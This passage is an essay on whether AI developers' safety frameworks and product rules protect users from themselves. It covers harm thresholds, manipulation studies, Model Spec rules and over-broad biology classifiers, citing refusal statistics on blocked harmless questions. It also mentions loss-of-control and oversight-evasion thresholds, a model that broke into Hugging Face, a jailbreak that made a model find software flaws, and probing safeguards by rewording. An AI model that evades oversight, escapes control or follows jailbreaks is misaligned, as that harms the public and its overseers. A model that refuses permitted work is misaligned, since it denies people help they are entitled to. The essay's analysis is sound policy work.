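California's definition is narrow. The deaths, injuries or losses must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law also excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, much like OpenAI's "net new" criterion. The single-incident requirement matters for users because it would probably exclude the wrong medicine doses, which would cause deaths one at a time in thousands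 of homes.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

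The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach, or by its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, singles out four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Users belong to the public and have fundamental rights, so the European definition could cover more harms to users than the American ones. It would still not cover a risk to one consenting adult, because that risk would not spread at scale.

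### The user as a possible attacker

The companies are clearer about who causes the harm than about who suffers it, and all three discuss users as people who might harm others. OpenAI lists its safeguards against misuse under the heading "Safeguards against malicious users", and its examples are professional hackers and terrorists. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

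Suppose the only person at risk is a consenting user, such as the self-experimenter whose microbe cannot spread and whose request would yield nothing useful to an attacker. No biological or cyber threshold would justify refusing the request. One death is far below every numerical floor, and it would be odd to call it a catastrophe or a severe harm in Google DeepMind's sense.

Consenting groups are a slightly harder case. If sixty adults agreed to take part in a dangerous experiment together and all of them died, their deaths would count under OpenAI's legal floor, which has no exception for consent. A restriction aimed at that case could be paternalist. But nothing suggests that OpenAI had such a case in mind, and it would be a strange reason to restrict millions of users.

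The companies also relax the restrictions for reasons of other people's safety. OpenAI argues for trust-based access on the grounds that the people granted it will not use the model in a way that creates a risk of severe harm. Anthropic likewise offers trusted users exemptions from its classifiers. Neither company offers to lift a restriction because the user understands and accepts the danger to themselves. If these thresholds existed to protect users, that would be an obvious exception to include, at least for a soft paternalist.

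The biological and cyber thresholds are based on harm to third parties, according to the three-question test. The evidence for this is strongest for OpenAI, which mentions terrorism and disruption to public life. It is weakest for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which doesn't identify attackers or victims, though the term "cyber attack" implies a victim who did not agree to it.

Two passages come closer to protecting users. The first, in OpenAI's legal text, covers CBRN "attacks or accidents", and an accident can kill the person who causes it. But the text sets a floor of more than 50 people, so it excludes a careless hobbyist who poisons only themselves, and an accident large enough to count would mostly kill bystanders. The second is Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with a model,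 so the victims could include its users.

Other developers' frameworks fit the same pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the companies with such policies. The versions all four published in 2025 covered people who might use a model to attack others. Meta worried about low- and moderately skilled people gaining biological and chemical weapons, and Amazon about non-experts doing so. Microsoft tracked weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, while xAI wrote of bad actors who might injure people or damage property. The frameworks are similar partly because companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria, so agreement among the companies is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view independently.

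### AI research and loss of control

The remaining thresholds concern models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. The three-question test works less well here because these harms have no obvious victim and often no malicious user.

OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research. One sign would be that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and that this pace lasts several months.

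Anthropic would consider its own research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would do the same if the rate of AI progress doubled, automated research was a plausible cause, and further acceleration seemed likely. A doubling is demanding because gains multiply from year to year. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year. At double the rate, two years' progress would happen in one, making training 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective.

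Google DeepMind has one level for a model that makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly comparable cost. It also has a level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

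The companies describe the resulting harm in broad terms. OpenAI is concerned that new risks would appear faster than its oversight could find them. Google DeepMind refers to society's reduced ability to manage AI risks, and Anthropic to disruption of the global balance of power. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. In all these cases the possible victims include nearly everyone, so the safeguards would protect users too. That does not make them paternalist, because no user can accept the loss of human control for everyone else.

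Most of the new burdens fall on the developer. OpenAI requires only security controls at the High level for self-improvement, not additional safeguards against customers. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also recommends that developers adopt an internal usage policy that even the chief executive could not easily get around. Google DeepMind applies its deployment safeguards to risky internal uses as well as public releases. It recommends stronger protection of model weights for self-improvement capabilities than for biological or cyber capabilities.

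These measures can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to its computing costs. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires it during reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for all its more capable models. OpenAI did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Vetting customers would not have prevented that breach, since no malicious customer was involved.

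These thresholds may still restrict customers. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the same part of its policy, it asks for evidence that models are unlikely to deceive or manipulate users. This treats users as people to protect, but from the model's behaviour rather than their own choices.

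## Where do developers protect users from themselves?

Developers protect users from themselves mainly through ordinary product rules, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with suicide. The closest case in the safety frameworks is the threshold for harmful manipulation, because the person harmed may be the user.

### Manipulation in the frameworks

Google DeepMind added this threshold in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches it when its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" on high-stakes matters, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. The company advises against very costly security for such models, because it expects the harm to build slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

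*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. It describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded each participant's views on a topic, then randomly assigned them to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model without those instructions, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and observed what people did, for instance in a simulated investment or a choice between dietary supplements.

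The models were most manipulative when researchers told them to be. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. King warns that behaviour in these studies may not carry over to ordinary life. Changing someone's choice of supplement also falls far short of severe harm, so the studies mostly show that Google DeepMind can measure manipulation, and provide little evidence about whether any model is near the threshold.

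OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The highest persuasion level in the 2023 version described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

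Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now leave it partly to regulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the company's reasoning unconvincing, arguing that a problem can need a response from society and still be partly the developer's responsibility.

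OpenAI's reasoning fits a model that writes good campaign leaflets better than it fits the one its old top level described. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests could presumably empty many bank accounts, and the losses could plausibly reach hundreds of billions. OpenAI might have found it easier to argue that nobody can yet measure such an ability reliably.

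OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reintroduced persuasion in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation". The likely reason is the EU's Code of Practice, which, unlike California's law, names harmful manipulation.

OpenAI covers manipulation narrowly. It uses a broad phrase, "the strategic distortion of human behavior", but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. None resembles the case of a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot. OpenAI sets risk tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand.

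### Manipulation with and without consent

Suppose a fraudster sets up a chatbot that befriends pensioners and persuades them to hand over their savings. The pensioners chat and send the money willingly, but they are still victims because the fraudster has deceived them, so stopping the fraudster is not paternalist. Google DeepMind's threshold seems meant for cases like this, since it belongs to the part of the framework about "threat actors" who misuse models.

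A model can also harm users when no fraudster is involved. A developer might train a model to win users' approval and end up with one that flatters them into bad decisions. A developer that fixes this is protecting users from a defect in its own product, much as a toy maker does by keeping lead out of the paint.

The case is different when an informed adult wants to be manipulated. A smoker might ask a model to frighten them, exaggerate the dangers and play on their guilt until they quit. Because the smoker understands and has agreed to this, a developer who refused for the smoker's own good would override an informed choice. That objection would not apply if the messages were meant for an unsuspecting colleague, who has not agreed to be manipulated.

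OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar case from politics. A 41-year-old father considering voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his view. The model should give him general arguments for the other side, but not a case tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that if the model agreed, anyone could evade the ban on targeted political persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, not that the father might regret changing his mind. He is like Mill's honest buyer of poison, who puts up with a rule aimed at somebody else. Whether the rule is worth it depends on how many people would try this trick and how much tailoring adds to a message's effect.

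### Rules outside the thresholds

The Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Users, app developers and OpenAI's own instructions to the model in a particular product can't override a "root" rule. App developers can override a developer-level rule, but their users can't. Users can override a user-level rule by asking. OpenAI prefers to make rules "guidelines", which context alone can override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". The levels therefore show where a user's informed consent makes a difference.

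| Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Can an adult user waive it? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage or enable self-harm | No | The user |
| Do not undermine the user's human relationships | No | The user |
| Do not give detailed instructions for illicit or dangerous activities | No | Other people, and sometimes the user |
| Give medical, legal and financial information without definitive advice | No, but the app's developer can | The user |
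| Be supportive in conversations about mental health | Yes | The user |

OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice. An update in December 2025 added principles for teenagers, and another in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to them (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The notes on these updates mention no change to the adult rules on self-harm or emotional reliance.

OpenAI's general aims for the Model Spec include preventing serious harm "to users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A rule that looks paternalistic may therefore exist partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

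Anthropic also keeps such rules out of its framework, which has no threshold for manipulation, self-harm or emotional dependence. In 2025 its Usage Policy prohibited promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm. It also required businesses that gave the public medical advice using Anthropic's models to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose the use of AI. The review requirement protects patients more from careless businesses than from their own decisions.

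### Teenagers and people in crisis

Protecting teenagers from their own choices raises few philosophical objections, since Mill never extended his harm principle to children. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate rules for teenagers because their developmental needs differ from those of adults. With users aged 13 to 17, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities, substance misuse, sexualised or violent role-play, or attempts to conceal harm.

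In August 2026 the company went further and introduced a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can receive warnings in a few high-risk situations, now including signs of an eating disorder. The company's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, now also report how well each model meets its standards for teenagers on subjects such as self-harm and age-restricted goods. Some features have nothing to do with danger, such as steering teenagers who seem to be cutting corners on homework towards working through the problem. Few adults would object to this kind of paternalism towards teenagers.

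Age checks can affect adults too. ChatGPT moves people to the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18, and the software will presumably misjudge some adults. Those adults lose access to some content for the sake of teenagers, which is impure paternalism. The natural remedy is to let them prove their age. Proof of age is evidence that someone is old enough to decide for themselves, but not that other people are safe, so by the third question of the test the rule protects users. In 2025 Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, which avoids the need for a teenage version but excludes teenagers.

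Soft paternalism also applies to adults in crisis, because their choices may not be voluntary. The self-harm rule in the Model Spec applies when the context strongly suggests that the user's life is in danger, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one example, someone who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern and suggest a crisis line instead of naming a shop. In another, someone who has gone two nights without sleep and feels close to "universal truths" asks for the cheapest next-day flight to Iceland. The model should suggest resting and talking to a professional or a loved one, and should not search for flights.

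A soft paternalist could accept both responses, because they are mild and the user can easily find a shop or a flight elsewhere. But the model has only a few sentences to go on and will sometimes be wrong. The case for interfering is much stronger with the rope, where a mistake could be fatal, than with the flight, where it might cost a few hundred dollars. By Feinberg's reasoning, the model should find the flight once it is clear the traveller is merely excited.

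In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had also been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which were better at handling them at the time. A fallback for a flagged biology question instead gives the user a weaker model.

### Adults who know what they want

The rule on medical advice withholds little from competent adults. In OpenAI's example, a user feels dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The model should explain that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a common cause and describe when to see a doctor, but it should not give a diagnosis. OpenAI also worries about the model's own mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Much of this caution isn't paternalist, because a developer can doubt its model without doubting the user's competence, but this justification will weaken as models become more accurate.

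Emotional reliance is a harder case. Since October 2025, a root rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has barred its models from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human relationships. Companies that build companion chatbots on these models can't switch the rule off. The rule does not forbid attachment. The model may tell a user with romantic feelings for it that this is fine as long as the rest of their life does not suffer. The Model Spec also forbids the model to flirt unprompted. The flirting rule restrains the product, which is reasonable because a company may profit when lonely people keep talking.

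But suppose an adult finds other people exhausting, understands exactly what a chatbot is, and would rather spend their evenings with one. The rule gives them no way to opt out, so for them it is hard paternalism. A soft paternalist could reply that dependence makes the choice less voluntary, as addiction does. This is plausible for some users, but the rule applies to everyone, whether or not dependence has affected their choice.

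### Lethal doses, home-made drugs and gene therapy

A nurse, a crime writer, a worried parent and a suicidal person might all ask what dose of a medicine is fatal. OpenAI promises users of ChatGPT easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", so the parent should at least learn the safe limit and whom to call. The model should refuse anyone who asks for a painless way to die. A few people who ask about lethal doses may want to poison somebody else, but the model should refuse to help with suicide even if the user is the only person at risk.

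For most people in crisis, this rule is soft paternalism supported by good evidence. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that the wish to die often passes. The rule is harder to defend for a terminally ill adult who has made a settled decision in a country where assisted dying is legal, because OpenAI is then overriding a voluntary choice.

The best defence of the rule is that the model can't verify the patient's story, and if it accepted such stories, people in crisis would soon learn to tell them. The patient can still ask a doctor, but a mistake with someone in crisis may be fatal. The rule therefore restricts the patient to protect other users whose choices are less voluntary, which seems a good enough reason.

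OpenAI has mixed reasons for restricting help with recreational drugs. Its models must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, though they may describe the drug in general terms and explain its dangers. The company treats such a recipe as an information hazard, alongside help with weapons. It also tells models to refuse when a user reveals an illegal purpose, because helping would implicitly endorse that purpose. The people who could be harmed include the user, neighbours exposed to fire or toxic fumes, and anyone who buys the drug. Buyers accept some of the risk, as smokers do, so they are not straightforward victims.

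Suppose a skilled chemist wants to make a single dose for personal use in a laboratory far from any neighbours. The danger to others nearly disappears, but the ban remains. The reason might still be the law, or that the model can't tell this chemist from a dealer. If the drug were also legal and the recipe useless to dealers, the user's own good would be almost the only reason left. The case for refusing is weakest when someone already has a drug and asks what not to mix it with, because refusing would make that person less safe and protect nobody else.

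Of the ways users might harm themselves, self-administered gene therapy comes closest to the biological thresholds. In 2017 the American biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with gene-editing material to try to grow bigger muscles. California later required sellers of gene-therapy kits to state that the kits are not for self-administration, which resembles the warning label Mill accepted for poisons. Most such edits would affect only the user's body, so an informed adult who asks what trials have found, or what could go wrong, should get an answer. OpenAI's rule on medical advice similarly favours giving information with a disclaimer.

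However, some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and detailed help with making those viruses could overlap with what an attacker would want to know. A biology classifier might therefore block the same user's next question. As with the self-experimenter and the microbe, the user's consent addresses concerns about their own safety but not about attackers, and the refusal looks the same whichever concern prompted it.

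### Have self-regarding reasons entered the thresholds?

A critic might suspect that rules written to stop mass murder are gradually becoming rules about what is good for users. The best evidence for this is Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, which the company announced 16 months after its first framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the threshold as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. Google DeepMind's experiments also measured decisions about investments and supplements, where the person harmed by a bad decision is the one who made it.

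The critic can also point to how quickly the other protections have grown. Within a year, OpenAI extended its self-harm rule to cover signs of delusions and mania, added the rule on human relationships, and wrote separate principles for teenagers. Its system cards now include teenage safety test results alongside those on dangerous capabilities. Readers could easily take all of this for one safety programme with one justification.

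The evidence against drift is stronger. OpenAI's first framework already covered persuasion, but the company later removed it. When manipulation came back in 2026, OpenAI's examples were about elections and public opinion. Google DeepMind requires severe harm and groups manipulation with other kinds of misuse. All three companies have kept self-harm and emotional dependence out of their thresholds, while paternalist rules have multiplied in the product documents. In April 2025, OpenAI mentioned its research on emotional well-being only as work it was doing outside the framework.

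Concern for protecting users from themselves is still most likely to enter a framework through manipulation. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", and a popular chatbot could do a great deal of harm by harming many people slightly. If one persuaded ten million people to waste $100 each on useless supplements, they would lose $1 billion in total, though no buyer would lose much. They would be victims of manipulation if the chatbot had deceived them. But if it had told them the truth and they had bought the supplements anyway, a company that added up their losses to reach a threshold would be treating free choices as a catastrophe.

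## How much harmless use do the restrictions block?

Safeguards against biological weapons mostly stop people who would never attack anyone. The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which blocked almost every biology question when it came out in June 2026, as Anthropic knew it would. Anthropic has since loosened the rules a great deal for schoolwork and everyday health questions, but much less for professional research.

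### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small number of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

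Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers for biology and chemistry, alongside the narrower ones it already used against weapons requests. When a new classifier flagged a request in the Claude app, the app sent it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and showed the user a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

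In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained why the company chose a very broad classifier, accepting that it would frustrate honest users. Waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. A classifier that let dangerous requests through could have contributed to a catastrophe.

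Only part of this reasoning is about safety. Anthropic wouldn't release the model with weak safeguards because of the danger to the public, but a later release with precise safeguards would have protected the public too. Anthropic chose the earlier date to benefit its other users and presumably its own revenue. Biologists still lost little compared with a delay, which would have left them without Fable 5 for any purpose. That seems a good defence of using the broad classifier for the first few weeks, but it gets weaker the longer the classifier stays in place, because Anthropic has had more time to build a better one.

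### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and it calls these its safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin for cybersecurity by placing requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. The classifier blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus the probably harmless ones next to them, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

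The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise mistake for harmless ones. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may get answers only to requests within the margin, and those answers are of little use to an attacker.

A margin can also grow for weaker reasons. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Its own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on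 30 June. By Anthropic's own account, the technique had revealed no ability unique to its strongest models, so the new classifier reduced marginal risk very little, even though programmers had to put up with more mistakes.

### The August revision

In August Anthropic loosened the biology rules. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday requests, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or studying biology.

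Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the launch settings had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. After Anthropic loosened the safeguards, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, with requests now going to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development and promised a vetted route for researchers. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had the same biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

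The 85% figure measures the drop in biology requests that the classifier sends to the weaker model. If it used to send 1,000 a day, it would now send about 150, but we can't tell from the figure how many of those 150 are harmless. Anthropic also defines a mistake narrowly. It intends to block dual-use requests, so when the classifier stops a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, Anthropic counts that as a success, even though the researcher has lost help with harmless work. Any count of false positives that uses Anthropic's definition will therefore miss many of the people the restrictions could hurt most.

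### An outside test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small study by a pseudonymous tester, measured how often the early restrictions blocked harmless questions. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester gave both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 every question in the same way and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

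| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked which of three senses depends on chemicals.

The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 60 questions (72%) in the four biology, chemistry and medicine subjects, and none of the 60 questions in the other subjects. The tester also emphasized that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish a difference. If the classifier blocked both subjects at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten.

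The test has other limits. The tester took the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, used only one program (Anthropic's coding tool), and tested the classifier at only one point in time. The report is undated, but its results fit the launch settings much better than the August ones. Exam questions are also a poor sample of what people ask a chatbot. Still, the high-school result is hard to dismiss, and it matches Anthropic's statement that it blocked almost everything in biology.

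At launch, these blocks were closer to the intended result than to the classifier misfiring, which is how the tester described them. That is worse for the student, but it means Anthropic could predict the blocks.

### BioTIER and the cost of caution

A developer can get a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests by refusing everything. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, designed its BioTIER benchmark to expose this. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts by 15 experts with PhDs. The experts sorted them into three tiers:

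- 249 prompts cover the narrowest and most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with almost anyone.
- 149 cover dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 cover harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive subjects, which models should always answer.

Each model gets a "refuse" score, the share of prompts in the first two tiers that it declines, and a "permit" score, the share of harmless prompts that it answers. The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times, and three other AI models voted on whether each reply contained what the prompt asked for.

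Among 52 models, refuse scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models had permit scores above 98%, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 76.3%. Its mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which suggests that it misjudged which sensitive questions were harmful rather than refusing biology questions in general.

Increasing safety does not always block this much harmless use. Between May and July, the refuse score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its permit score changed by no more than about two percentage points.

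SecureBio began testing models regularly in October. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, had a permit score of 37.3% on 29 October, far below the score of any model in the July paper. A week later, its permit score had risen to 56.7%, while its refuse score had stayed near 99%. Over roughly the same month, the refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while its permit score stayed between 97% and 99%. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks outside the models, so the companies had probably adjusted their classifiers.

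The Opus result is the best evidence that Anthropic had been blocking more than it needed to. In one week the model began answering roughly 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts, while refusing almost the same number of hazardous ones. As far as BioTIER can measure, the earlier refusals of those harmless prompts had protected nobody. Opus 5.5 still left more than two in five of the harmless prompts unanswered.

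Anthropic could reasonably reply that BioTIER does not test jailbreaks. A narrower classifier might refuse every direct request for dangerous information and still be easier to jailbreak, and protecting against jailbreaks is half the purpose of the margin. To show that the wider margin was worthwhile, Anthropic would need to publish how much harder the margin made it to jailbreak the classifier.

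BioTIER also can't measure how often ordinary users are refused. Ten of the 24 themes in its harmless tier are close to dangerous topics, so borderline questions are more common in it than in normal use. It also counts refusing an unverified user's dual-use question as correct, so, like Anthropic's own figures, it leaves out the blocked vaccine researcher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's BioTIER results, cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests. A refusal might delay a student with an exam question by ten seconds, or a laboratory investigating a failed experiment by a week.

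### Why almost every flag is a mistake

Most of the queries that even a good classifier flags will be harmless, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that users send 1,000,000 queries, of which 10 are malicious, and that the classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The classifier catches 9.5 malicious queries on average. It also flags 5% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 50,000. So only about one in 5,000 flagged queries is malicious, even though the classifier classifies 95% of queries correctly.

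Cutting the false-positive rate by 85%, from 5% to 0.75%, would reduce the wrong flags to about 7,500. About one flagged query in 800 would then be malicious. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless query in 100,000. These figures depend heavily on how common malicious queries are. If 1,000 of the million queries were malicious, about one flag in 54 would be right at the original 5% false-positive rate.

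The classifier can still be worth using despite these ratios. Nearly everyone who sets off an airport metal detector is innocent, and few people want to get rid of metal detectors. But the ratios mean that the developer learns little about a user from one flag. A flag might justify sending a question to a weaker model, since the loss is small and ends with that question. It could not justify banning the user or reporting them to the police, because the user is almost certainly innocent.

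An average rate also doesn't show which users are blocked. A 5% false-positive rate could mean that every user has one query in twenty blocked, or that 5% of queries are about biology and the classifier blocks all of them. The second system would seem excellent to a historian but useless to a biologist. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That could be true even if the classifier blocked nearly all biology queries, because most people were asking about something else.

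### The safeguards that users could not see

Users knew when Fable 5 blocked a biology question, but Anthropic had planned to restrict help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the original system card, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, and retraining a small part of the model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

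Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of harm to others if it sped up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that critics suspected Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic may have had both motives, and its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

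The secrecy caused most of the anger. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, was milder about the biology and cyber filters and described them as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles.

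Anthropic gave way on 11 June, two days after the launch. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time. Anthropic explained that it had hidden the safeguards because people can probe a visible one by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer has to block a wide range of nearby requests as well. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker nothing to learn from, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives until it improved the classifiers.

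The hidden version might well have been better by a simple count of blocked requests. Anthropic estimated that it would have affected about 300 queries per million. But each mistake would have done more damage, because a researcher might have built on a deliberately weakened answer for weeks. Everyone else would have had to wonder whether a poor answer had been weakened on purpose.

Secrecy would also have made Anthropic's claim of few mistakes almost impossible to check. The tester with the exam questions could count 43 blocks because each one produced an error message, and BioTIER also depends on telling answers from refusals. Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, even though this meant more false positives. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this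 category of restriction.

### Too much protection is not the same as paternalism

A restriction can be excessive and still exist to protect other people, so a company that refuses to discuss giraffes is not necessarily being paternalistic. If a fire brigade evacuates a whole town because of a small gas leak in one kitchen, it has overreacted, but it hasn't tried to save the residents from their own choices. Its mistake is imposing a burden far larger than the danger requires, when a smaller one would have worked about as well.

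Fable 5's biology restrictions fit this description. Anthropic blocked the giraffe question, which no one thinks is dangerous, because it did not trust its classifier to tell such questions from dangerous ones and was unwilling to let the dangerous ones through. This reason does not depend on the student's own good, so it would pass Grill's filter, but it may not be strong enough to justify a margin this wide.

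The choice of fallback model is further evidence that the restrictions were not meant to protect the person asking. At launch, when someone asked Fable 5 about their blood test, Opus 4.8 answered instead. If Anthropic had worried that patients couldn't cope with medical information, it would have made no sense to pass the question to a less capable model that would answer it anyway. By contrast, when OpenAI wanted to protect people in distress, it sent their conversations to models that were better at handling them.

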